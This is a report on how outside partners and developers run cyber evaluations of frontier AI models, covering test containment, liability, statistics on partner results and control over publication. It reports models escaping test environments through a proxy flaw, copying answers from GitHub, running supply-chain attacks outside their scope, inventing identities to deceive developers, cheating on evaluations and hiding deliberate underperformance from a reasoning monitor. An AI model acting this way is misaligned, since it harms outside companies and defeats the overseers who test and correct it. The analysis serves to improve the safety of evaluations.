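AISI's own test looks like a weak case for an exception. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, which it could have stored locally. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says both ranges in the test could technically be solved without the open internet. A live connection adds more realism when testers want to know whether a model can deceive strangers or open accounts under false names. But those tests are the most likely to harm outsiders, so testers should first try to get the same information from simulated people and services.

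### Options between a sealed network and the open internet

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte del*, summarising an article by Ava Callegari, describes a staged approach. Testers start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for some actions. The stages can combine several kinds of partial access.

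| Option | What the model can do | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Local copies of software | Download tools that the tester has stored | The model can't use a tool that the tester left out |
| Recorded web pages | Search and read a saved part of the web | The model can't log in, post or find new information |
| Imitation services | Upload software, send email or open accounts on copies | Simulated users may react unnaturally, and the model may recognise the copies |
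| Filtered live access | Use approved sites through a monitored gateway | Attacks that need other sites fail |
| Human approval | Act outside the environment after a person agrees | The test no longer shows how fast the model can work alone |

Imitation services seem the best choice for many attack tests. If Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious software to a copy of PyPI, Anthropic would have learned that the model could plan and carry out the attack, and no real company would have installed the software. The test would not have shown how real security scanners respond, unless the builder had simulated those too. Building convincing copies takes time, but several customers could share the cost.

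Filtered access preserves more realism, but one permitted site may be enough to spoil a test. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, allowed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model to reach a few sites for software updates. One was GitHub, which held the test's answers, and the model copied them. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes this case and also explains how OpenAI's models got out during the in-house test. Their environment had no direct internet access, but the models exploited a flaw in its proxy, a go-between server that fetched software packages.

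A local copy of the software with no onward connection would have removed that route. Someone would have to update the copy between tests, and the model might fail because a package was missing. The tester can make such failures less likely by reading the first few runs and adding legitimate tools the model tried to install.

### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic moved its high-risk in-house cyber tests to stronger isolation. It also made more use of its own models to look for weaknesses in its test environments, which it had done since developing Claude Mythos Preview. A search of records from recent in-house tests found that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, but none had led to a breach outside the test environment.

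Anthropic now requires every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules for partners. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner will decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic says it follows the same rules in-house. In its announcement, it doesn't explain how it will check that partners comply.

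After the announcement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls". Some of Anthropic's measures are preventive, including the isolation check before every evaluation. Their success will depend on whether partners with two or three days to test a model carry them out.

AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and says all its other evaluations already used them. It is also introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable, and auditing past tests for similar behaviour. It concedes that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

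Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of runs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with partners and how it handles requests for internet access, credentials, stop conditions and incident notices. It also said it would bring together evaluators, government institutes and other developers to work on shared practices.

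Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI agreed to take part. As of December 2026, Irregular does not appear to have published it. Its chief executive published an 11,000-word post on AI security in August, but Bloomberg reports that the post didn't address the technical details of what had gone wrong.

The federal practices are the closest thing to a shared American standard, but they are voluntary. NIST plans to update its main guidance on responding to security incidents and to convene a group on monitoring and containing agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

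Mitiga's chief operating officer objects that the practices are written for AI developers and testers rather than for the companies their agents might attack. The practices tell operators to notify those companies and share timelines and transcripts with them, but give the companies little help detecting an attack themselves. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

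### Who is liable

Irregular and its customers haven't published their contracts, so outsiders don't know who agreed to pay for a breach. ComplexDiscovery notes that liability would depend on those contracts, the facts of the incident and the law that applies. It describes measures such as limiting network access as recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations.

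Both the partner and the developer could be at fault. The partner configured the network and was best placed to close the connection. The developer trained the model and removed its safeguards, and Anthropic also wrote a prompt that was false. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this was part of a blameless review, so it probably wasn't accepting legal liability.

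A contract between the developer and the partner generally can't stop an affected company from making a claim against either, but it can divide the cost of any damage between them. They usually do this with an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Its value to the developer depends on any cap and on what the partner can afford. Suppose a partner charges $500,000 for a test, limits its liability to that fee, and leaves open a connection that causes $5 million of damage. If the developer has to pay the affected companies, it can recover only $500,000 from the partner and must bear the other $4.5 million. A small partner may not be able to pay much more even without a cap, so the developer should ask what the partner's insurance covers.

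If an affected company sued for negligence, the court would have to decide whether the developer and the partner had taken reasonable care. National Law Review's contributors expect the federal practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care, although the agencies say the practices aren't legal guidance. If courts do use them that way, a partner that skips the isolation check will find it harder to defend itself after October 2026. Several companies have now disclosed open connections, which also makes the danger more foreseeable.

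Lawsuits could also affect what companies keep and share. According to ComplexDiscovery, US federal court rules may require a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit to preserve relevant logs. A contract that requires the partner to delete its records should therefore suspend deletion after an incident. National Law Review's contributors advise companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to keep legal protections. Those protections could leave the other company, or the victims, without facts they need. The contract can require each side to hand over its timeline and technical records while keeping legal advice private.

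Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The terms should also cover who pays for the first response. An investigation can take months, but an affected company needs help at once, so the developer and the partner could split the initial costs equally and settle the final shares when they know the cause.

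## Reading a partner's results against in-house results

An outside partner may confirm an in-house finding, contradict it, or answer a question that the developer's staff hadn't asked. There are published examples of each, but some rest on only ten runs, and others leave out details readers need to judge them.

### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was such a large advance in cyber ability that the company was starting a programme of more than $100 million to secure important software. According to Epoch AI, sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. More in-house results were unlikely to persuade them, so an outside test was especially useful.

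AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the model's results on The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack runs from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. AISI says it built the range, although it has also thanked SpecterOps for designing and building its ranges. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

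These results support Anthropic's claim of a real advance, but only against weak targets. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, the seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

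AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint.

### What ten runs can show

The increase from three completions in ten runs to six in ten could plausibly be chance, because the sample is small. Fisher's exact test measures how likely such a gap would be if the two checkpoints were equally good. Together, they completed The Last Ones in 9 of 20 runs. If they were equally good, all 167,960 ways to place those nine successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. In 31,060 of these, or 18.5%, the older checkpoint gets three successes or fewer. An equally uneven result in the other direction is just as likely, so two equally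 good checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.37).

The test doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal either. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). If the same rates had held over 30 runs each, giving 9 and 18 successes, the p-value would have been about 0.04. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% would need roughly 50 runs of each version. At 100 million tokens a run, the comparison would use up to 10 billion tokens.

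Results from the other range, Cooling Tower, add a little evidence. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts there, the difference between zero and three completions has a p-value of 0.21. Combining the two ranges gives 3 completions in 20 attempts for the older checkpoint and 9 in 20 for the newer one, with a p-value of about 0.08. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably better, as AISI says, but the completions alone don't establish this. AISI can also compare how many steps each run finished, which uses more of the data.

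The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower three times, so it is capable of doing so. The older checkpoint may also have been able to, despite its earlier failure, because even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound).

A perfect score on a few tasks is also hard to interpret. AISI's collection of narrower cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens per task. The collection is therefore too easy to measure the limit of the model's ability, and AISI has since built harder ranges.

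A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would give a very precise success rate for that network, but they wouldn't show whether the model could attack a different one.

### Two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, allows a closer comparison because it reports both in-house tests and Irregular's tests of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds some detail.

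| Run by | Test | Attempts at each task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SRE-Bench: analysing 262 compiled programs without their source code | Four | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI | Sandbox Bench: breaking 22 pieces of software similar to some in OpenAI's own systems | Not given | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| OpenAI | Attacks on a real browser and a real operating system, with experts supervising | Not given | Both succeeded | Not given |
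| Irregular | FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Not given | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| Irregular | CyScenarioBench: ten long attacks | Not given | 59% on average | 27% on average |
| Irregular | Short challenges on evading detection | Not given | 52% on average | 51% on average |

OpenAI and Irregular agree that Astra is much better at attacking than Sol. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one on FrontierCyber less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The CyScenarioBench results are harder to judge, because Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and Sol solved six, a difference with a p-value of about 0.30. The average success rates are more persuasive, but only if they come from many runs, and neither company reports the number of runs.

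OpenAI's and Irregular's tests gave different results when Astra attacked hardened targets, meaning systems with strong modern defences. The difference matters because OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model it tested solved any of its seven "Elite" challenges.

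OpenAI's staff did see such attacks succeed. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

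The in-house test probably brought out more of Astra's ability. OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that can share the work), and let it run for more than a day. Irregular doesn't publish its time limit or token budget, or say whether safeguards were on. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, but this is weak evidence of a limit on its ability, because a model able to solve about a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

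A manager who had only Irregular's report might have given Astra a lower rating. OpenAI's own staff found the more dangerous ability, which is to be expected if they know better how to get the most from their model. OpenAI says it combined benchmarks with expert assessments, including Irregular's, but doesn't say how much weight it gave each. The in-house attacks presumably counted for more, since they were the ones that succeeded against hardened targets.

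Irregular found almost no difference between Astra and Sol in evasion, meaning how well a model stays hidden on a network. None of the in-house tests in the card's cyber capability section measured this, so someone who read only OpenAI's results might have assumed that Astra had improved at every part of an attack.

Irregular's difficulty labels may be a poor guide to what models find difficult. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, and Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, though this could be chance.

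### AISI's hardest range

The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card includes an in-house cyber range and outside cyber tests by Irregular, CAISI and AISI. The cyber capability section of Astra's card has no in-house range and only one outside evaluator, Irregular. The published evidence on whether Astra could attack a whole network was therefore fairly thin at release.

AISI filled much of this gap on 1 December with results from Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong defences and no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months on it and had predicted that no model released in 2026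 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

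A dozen runs are enough when the results are this lopsided. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 78%. Even if Sol had only three attempts and failed them all, a split this clean between the two models would occur by luck about once in 455 times.

The result confirms OpenAI's Critical rating with a different kind of test. OpenAI's staff had tested attacks on single pieces of software, while AISI gave the model a goal and a whole network. But the evidence arrived three months after release, so it played no part in the original decision.

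It also has a flaw that more runs wouldn't have exposed. A faulty router setting let the models appear to be inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. All 23 successful runs had this advantage. The range also had automatic defences but no security team to respond to an alarm. The NCSC says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC also thinks many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

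### Does Astra stay within its scope?

The in-house and outside results on this question support opposite conclusions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will attack something outside its scope when its task is difficult or impossible. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI says that Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The system card describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

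AISI designed its test around recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. The model gets a difficult cyber challenge in which previous attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulate internet responses, so the attacks can't harm anyone outside the test. AISI turned the classifiers off and counted supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

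Astra was safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but more than four times as likely as Sol to go outside the permitted scope in AISI's. Both results can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to do so. In what appears to be OpenAI's test, the forbidden target is a weak server placed near the permitted one. AISI's test included a whole simulated internet. Astra may have learned to leave a nearby server alone without learning a general rule about scope. AISI's result therefore contradicts OpenAI's broad claim, but not its figure of 0%. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that finding no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

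The card gives different figures for AISI's test. It reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more clearly. With that many runs, the 95% confidence interval around 12% is about 9% to 15%, so chance can't explain the gap between 12% and 29.2%. AISI published its own account 25 days after the card. The two figures may come from different rounds of testing or from different definitions of an attack.

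Clearer instructions cut the rate thirtyfold, which is a strong reason to write them. But a developer could easily miss the remaining 0.4%. If it ran the test 100 times, it would have a 67% chance of seeing no attacks. Seeing none in 100 runs rules out only rates above about 3%, and seeing none in 500 rules out only rates above about 0.6%. A partner that ran an open-ended test 1,500 times before a release should expect about six attacks at a rate of 0.4%.

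Both tests are also harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. In AISI's test, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The finding is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, but AISI points out that models in earlier incidents attacked real systems after wrongly calling them fake. OpenAI's test has a similar weakness, because Astra often wondered whether the task was impossible on purpose, and a model that suspects a trap may behave well only for that reason.

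AISI also recorded how often the models requested permission, which a success rate would not show. Astra tried to request the user's permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Sol and GPT-5.5 never requested permission. A developer could respond by ensuring that automated replies never sound like approval.

These findings didn't affect the Critical rating, which depends on what a model can do. OpenAI put them in the card's alignment section. It had AISI's figure of 60 in 499 before the release and went ahead with extra monitoring.

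### Finding what the developer missed

In the clearest published case of an outside team finding something the developer had missed, CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the team found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

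OpenAI had done its own testing of the product, so the partner's result added to what in-house testing had found. The result also needed little statistical argument, because one working attack proves that a flaw exists.

While testing Astra, AISI found that summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing from the service ordinary users get, with up to 80% absent in long simulated cyber runs. AISI had planned to use those summaries to monitor its own cyber tests. OpenAI's staff can read the full reasoning, so they had less reason to check whether outsiders were getting the summaries.

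### When agreement is weak evidence

In-house and outside results sometimes agree because both come from the same tasks. Anthropic lists five in-house cyber evaluations in its card for Claude Opus 5. One is Irregular's CyScenarioBench, and two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, are public benchmarks that OpenAI also uses. The Decoder reports that AISI built its advanced capture-the-flag tasks with Irregular and another security firm, Crystal Peak Security. Anthropic, Irregular and AISI may therefore reach the same conclusion partly because Irregular helped design some of the tasks each of them used.

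ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model had probably seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. A partner that reran ExploitBench would probably also get 100%, which wouldn't show how much Astra relied on memory. OpenAI learned more by building a new version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on that version.

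A calculation shows the difference that new tasks make. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a high score comes from memory. A partner that repeats the same test will see a high score either way, so the chance is still 30% afterwards. Now suppose the partner uses unseen tasks, on which a capable model scores highly 90% of the time and a model that relied on memory does so only 10% of the time. If the score is high again, the chance that the first one came from memory falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about 5%. (These probabilities are invented.)

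Cheating can also make the two scores agree when both are wrong. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If neither the developer nor the partner notices the cheating, both scores will be too high.

A model that deliberately underperforms could get the same falsely low score in-house and from a partner, even if the partner uses completely different tasks. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of coding tasks and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning, and the monitor caught none of it. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide its underperformance.

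## Who controls what is published

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra did not report the higher rate of out-of-scope attacks that AISI later published in its own account. Many partners need the developer's permission to publish their own accounts.

### Four routes to the public

| Route | Who writes | Who approves | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in a system card | Developer | Developer | Only the figures the developer includes |
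| Partner's own post | Partner | Usually the developer | The method and results, as far as the partner describes them |
| Redacted report | Partner | Developer, for non-public facts | The conclusions, and sometimes how much the missing evidence matters |
| Nothing | Partner, for the developer only | Developer | Nothing, and often not even that a test took place |

The developer chooses which results to include in a system card and can reduce weeks of outside work to one paragraph. Developers sometimes announce partners' incidents too. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI described problems that two outside testers had identified, and Irregular published its own postmortem ten days later.

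A post under the partner's name usually gives more detail, but readers may assume the partner had more freedom than it did. METR opens its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

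Other partners could copy this note because it separates what OpenAI did from what it could have done. The same reviewer may have more influence next time. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's comments. They say the report lost nothing else important to its conclusions.

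A redacted report can draw on more confidential evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating developer. Each developer approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

Some findings stay almost entirely private. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the exercise found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic received a 26-page report, some METR staff received a redacted version, and the public got a short summary. Anthropic had fixed only some of the flaws by then, which is a good reason to withhold the details. But outsiders can't easily tell whether findings are withheld for a good reason or for convenience.

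Leaving some tests unpublished can mislead readers even if every published result is accurate. In a hypothetical example, partners run 100 tests and 30 of them find something worrying. Developers allow partners to publish 60% of the reassuring results but only 30% of the worrying ones. Readers then see 42 reassuring results and 9 worrying ones, and conclude that about 18% of tests find a problem when the true figure is 30%. Announcing each test before it starts would help, because readers could then ask about any that never produced a report.

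### What partners sign

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets a partner use its work in non-commercial research publications if OpenAI first reviews and approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit its review to those two grounds. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular.

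The partner also can't disclose confidential information without permission. Confidential information includes the output of any model that OpenAI hasn't released, the partner's own work based on that output, and the terms of the agreement.

Under the rule on unreleased models, if a partner finds something so alarming that OpenAI cancels the release, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to disclose it. The rule also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model. Cyber partners often test helpful-only versions, which are never released to the public, so on a plain reading their most important results stay confidential even after the launch. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but a cyber result would be badly out of date by then.

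In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

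Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said returning evaluators control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

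The people Reuters quoted were anonymous and described negotiations that were still changing. However, Anthropic confirmed in its reply that some evaluators need its approval, and OpenAI had already published contract terms that require OpenAI's approval. If OpenAI now gives up the right to approve the full text for all its partners, that would depart substantially from the 2025 excerpts.

### Trade secrets that are also evidence

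Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that computing and training details are commercially sensitive. Both companies worry that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to a rival, and Reuters reports that one measure under discussion was having employees watch embedded teams as they work. In cyber testing, a full record of how a model broke into a browser would help anyone attack that browser until its maker fixed the flaw. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

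A less respectable reason is that developers may fear an embedded assessment will uncover improprieties that damage their reputation or expose them to legal risk, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Evaluators answer that a trade secret may also be evidence of risk. METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is an example. Details of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research would interest both competitors and readers trying to judge whether the practice is dangerous. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

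The conflict should be easier to settle for cyber results, because much of the information readers need is harmless to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many attempts the model had, its token budget, or who wrote the prompt. A developer can publish these details and still withhold attack steps and unfixed flaws. Yet neither OpenAI nor Irregular reported the number of runs behind Astra's average scores.

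Evaluation partners also have information they want to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A developer might want to see a challenge to understand a surprising score, while the partner wants to hide it so that no future model trains on it. A vague account of a cyber test may therefore reflect the partner's caution rather than the developer's, and the report should state whose it was.

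Delaying publication is another way to control a finding. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A fixed period makes sense for a vulnerability, but less so for a finding that a model is good at attacking networks, because there may be nothing to fix.

### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

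Between September and November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced seven arrangements with outside assessors.

| Assessor | Subject and access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; access close to that of in-house risk staff | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Not given | Needs Anthropic's approval |
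| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards; access not settled at announcement | Not given | Not settled at announcement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' controls; selected models, training data and staff | Four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; checkpoints and monitoring records. A separate test of monitoring is planned | Not given | Subject to redaction |
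| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests; a handful of models, with transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | Subject to redaction; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not given | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, according to Reuters. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. The prospect of moving up a tier might tempt an evaluator to write a mild first report.

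Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six METR staff members embedded at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it tries to share it when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

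The terms at OpenAI differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce was due to start in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

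Critics compared the assessors' access with the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety staff OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

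Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

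OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise, as critics say. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. But Apollo and Transluce can disclose the limits on their work, which is better than an agreement whose terms are confidential. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it examines, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by thezvi.

### How well the compromises work

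The simplest compromise is to let the developer redact a report and let the evaluator disclose the redactions. METR's November report is an example. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the supporting evidence is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement unless a second evaluator sees the same material.

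Under Transluce's agreement, its full, unredacted findings also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes over redactions. The committee is independent of the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of OpenAI.

Another compromise is to forbid developers from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's terms include this rule, and Charnock and colleagues recommend it. It prevents the most obvious abuse, but many damaging facts about an unreleased model are also confidential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, and nobody outside the company can be sure of its motive. Narrow categories of redactable information agreed in advance, like those in METR's agreement with Anthropic, give better protection because the two sides only have to decide whether a fact fits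 a category.

Attestation is the hardest compromise to judge. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The reason for this rule is fair, since an employee may be mistaken or describe a plan that nobody carried out. If an engineer says that a broken harness spoiled half the runs in a test, Apollo may be able to confirm it from the records. But if the engineer says that a manager ignored a warning in a meeting, there may be no record, and Apollo could then publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed something that embarrasses it.

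Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. Disclosure doesn't help an employee who wants to speak privately, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who isn't on the approved list. Few employees may want to approach Apollo after the October dismissals.

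### Where cyber testing fits

None of the seven arrangements is described as a test of cyber capability, and none is with a supplier of cyber environments. Accenture's work at Anthropic comes closest because it includes evaluating and red-teaming models, which could cover cyberattacks, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention them. METR can report on incidents at Anthropic, which could include isolation failures during cyber tests.

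Irregular is not on either company's list, although it built the environments involved in incidents at four developers. Neither company has said that the new publication rights extend to Irregular or other cyber partners. A partner working under terms like those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts still needs written approval to publish, even if its finding is more urgent than anything in an alignment report.

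A developer could easily give its cyber partners the better terms, because neither a ban on vetoes nor a right to disclose redactions is specific to alignment. A cyber contract would need a clear category for attack details and unfixed flaws, and a deadline after which the partner can publish what is safe.

### What a published result should state

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report the claim they tested, the system and its safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading results. These details help a reader judge the test itself. To judge how far the developer controlled the result, the reader also needs to know:

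- who designed the scenario and built the environment;
- who ran the model, wrote the prompt and supplied the harness;
- who paid for the work, including any free credits or computing power;
- who had to approve the text, and what they had the right to block;
- who redacted anything, on what grounds, and whether the missing material affects the conclusions.
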